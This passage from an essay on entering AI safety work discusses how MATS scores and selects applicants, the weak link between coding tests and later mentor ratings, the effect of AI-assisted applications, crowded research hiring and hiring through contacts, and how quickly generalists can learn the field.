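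MATS says it welcomes technical researchers who have never done machine learning, provided they can show strong reasoning and research potential. Its mentors look for people who learn quickly and produce meaningful results, and MATS suggests papers, blog posts and open-source software as ways to show this. None of these requires a degree. But relevant experience still counts for a great deal, if the unsigned analysis describes the process correctly. For experimental research, it gives the formula for an applicant's score as

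0.50*R* + 0.35*T* + 0.15*P*,

where *R* is research skill, *T* technical ability and *P* personal skills such as communication. Machine learning engineering makes up half of *T*, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. A language model graded the applications, and roughly the top 600 applicants went on to the mentors.

The formula multiplies *R* by 0.85 if the applicant's research experience is in a neighbouring field and by 0.6 if it is in a distant one. Suppose a biologist scores 90 out of 100 for research skill before this adjustment. If her field counts as distant, her research skill adds 27 points to her total instead of 45. To make up the difference, she would need 51 more points for technical ability. AI might help her learn machine learning engineering quickly, but that skill counts for only 17.5% of the total. She would probably gain more from a small project in the area she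 is applying to, because it would make her research experience more relevant.

According to the same analysis, mentors in interpretability put most weight on mathematics and research skill. Mentors in AI control and oversight, who work on supervising AI systems that people may not be able to trust, gave more weight to software engineering and personal skills. Advice about how much background a newcomer needs should therefore specify the kind of research it applies to.

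On a standard coding test, a randomly chosen admitted applicant outscored a randomly chosen rejected one between 70% and 78% of the time. But in three cohorts, admitted applicants' scores had almost no relation to how mentors later rated their work.

Coding skill may still matter. Mentors who accept someone with a poor coding score usually have a reason, such as an excellent paper, so the weaker coders among the fellows tend to be strong in other ways, which can hide a real benefit of coding skill. The ratings may also be too crude to show that benefit, since a mentor who liked a fellow tended to rate her highly on everything. Still, the finding is some evidence that a timed coding test is a poor way to choose among people who are already good candidates. Everything in the application together explained only 8% to 34% of the differences in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

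AI is making applications harder to judge. Yao cites experiments by Cowgill and colleagues in which employers and investors became 4% to 9% less accurate at picking strong applicants when the applicants had access to ChatGPT. MATS reviewers seem to have marked down applications that a detector classed as AI-written, although the programme had no explicit policy on AI writing. Yao recommends adding some assessment without AI. However, an employer who wants to know how well an applicant works with an AI agent would have to watch the applicant use one.

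### Crowded research posts

Employers can also ask for more than the work requires when they have plenty of applicants. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering AI safety, reported in 2026 that research openings often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. They expected more than 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, in a field with a few thousand researchers. Openings outside research drew hundreds of applications, but often five or fewer came from people who met the core requirements.

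The two organisations based this on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders, and they call it anecdotal. They were also launching a residency for people who want to do something other than research, which gives them a reason to stress that shortage. But their account of competition for research posts fits the admission rates at ARENA and MATS.

Competition for jobs makes hiring records a poor guide to what the work requires. Suppose 40 applicants could do a job well and ten of them have doctorates. If the employer uses the doctorate to choose among them, the person hired will always have one, though the other 30 could also have done the work. If there were less competition, the same employer might hire any of these 40 people. A newcomer who gets no offers therefore can't tell from the rejections whether she has learned enough to do useful research.

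Personal contacts also affect who gets hired, which makes these records harder to interpret. In a small set of interviews in 2026, mostly with staff at organisations that do AI policy or help the field grow, nearly all interviewees indicated that they usually hired for non-research posts through people they knew. Contacts help researchers too. In the MATS analysis, a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation improved an applicant's chances more than any other kind of reference. Doctoral students and fellows make such contacts during their training, while people who study alone have to find them separately.

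### Learning the context in weeks

Several people in those interviews said that a competent senior generalist, meaning someone who runs operations, builds organisations or manages research programmes, could learn enough about AI safety within weeks to work in the field. They also said that such people's professional judgement and contacts take years, sometimes decades, to develop, so the estimate of weeks applies only to the part of the job that is specific to AI safety.

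One person who had run a small AI safety organisation doubted that anyone could learn the context that quickly without a lot of individual mentoring. Kairos and Constellation think how much context someone needs depends on the post. An experienced accountant or lawyer usually needs little knowledge of AI safety, while a programme manager has to understand the field well enough to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss.

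If anything similar holds for technical work, it favours people who already have a specialism. A security engineer with ten years' experience might learn in weeks which parts of an AI company most need protecting, because she can already judge whether a defence is sound. A safety researcher who wants to become a security engineer already knows why the work matters, but still has to learn what took the engineer ten years. AI may shorten that process too, but there is no evidence in the interviews that it cuts it to weeks.
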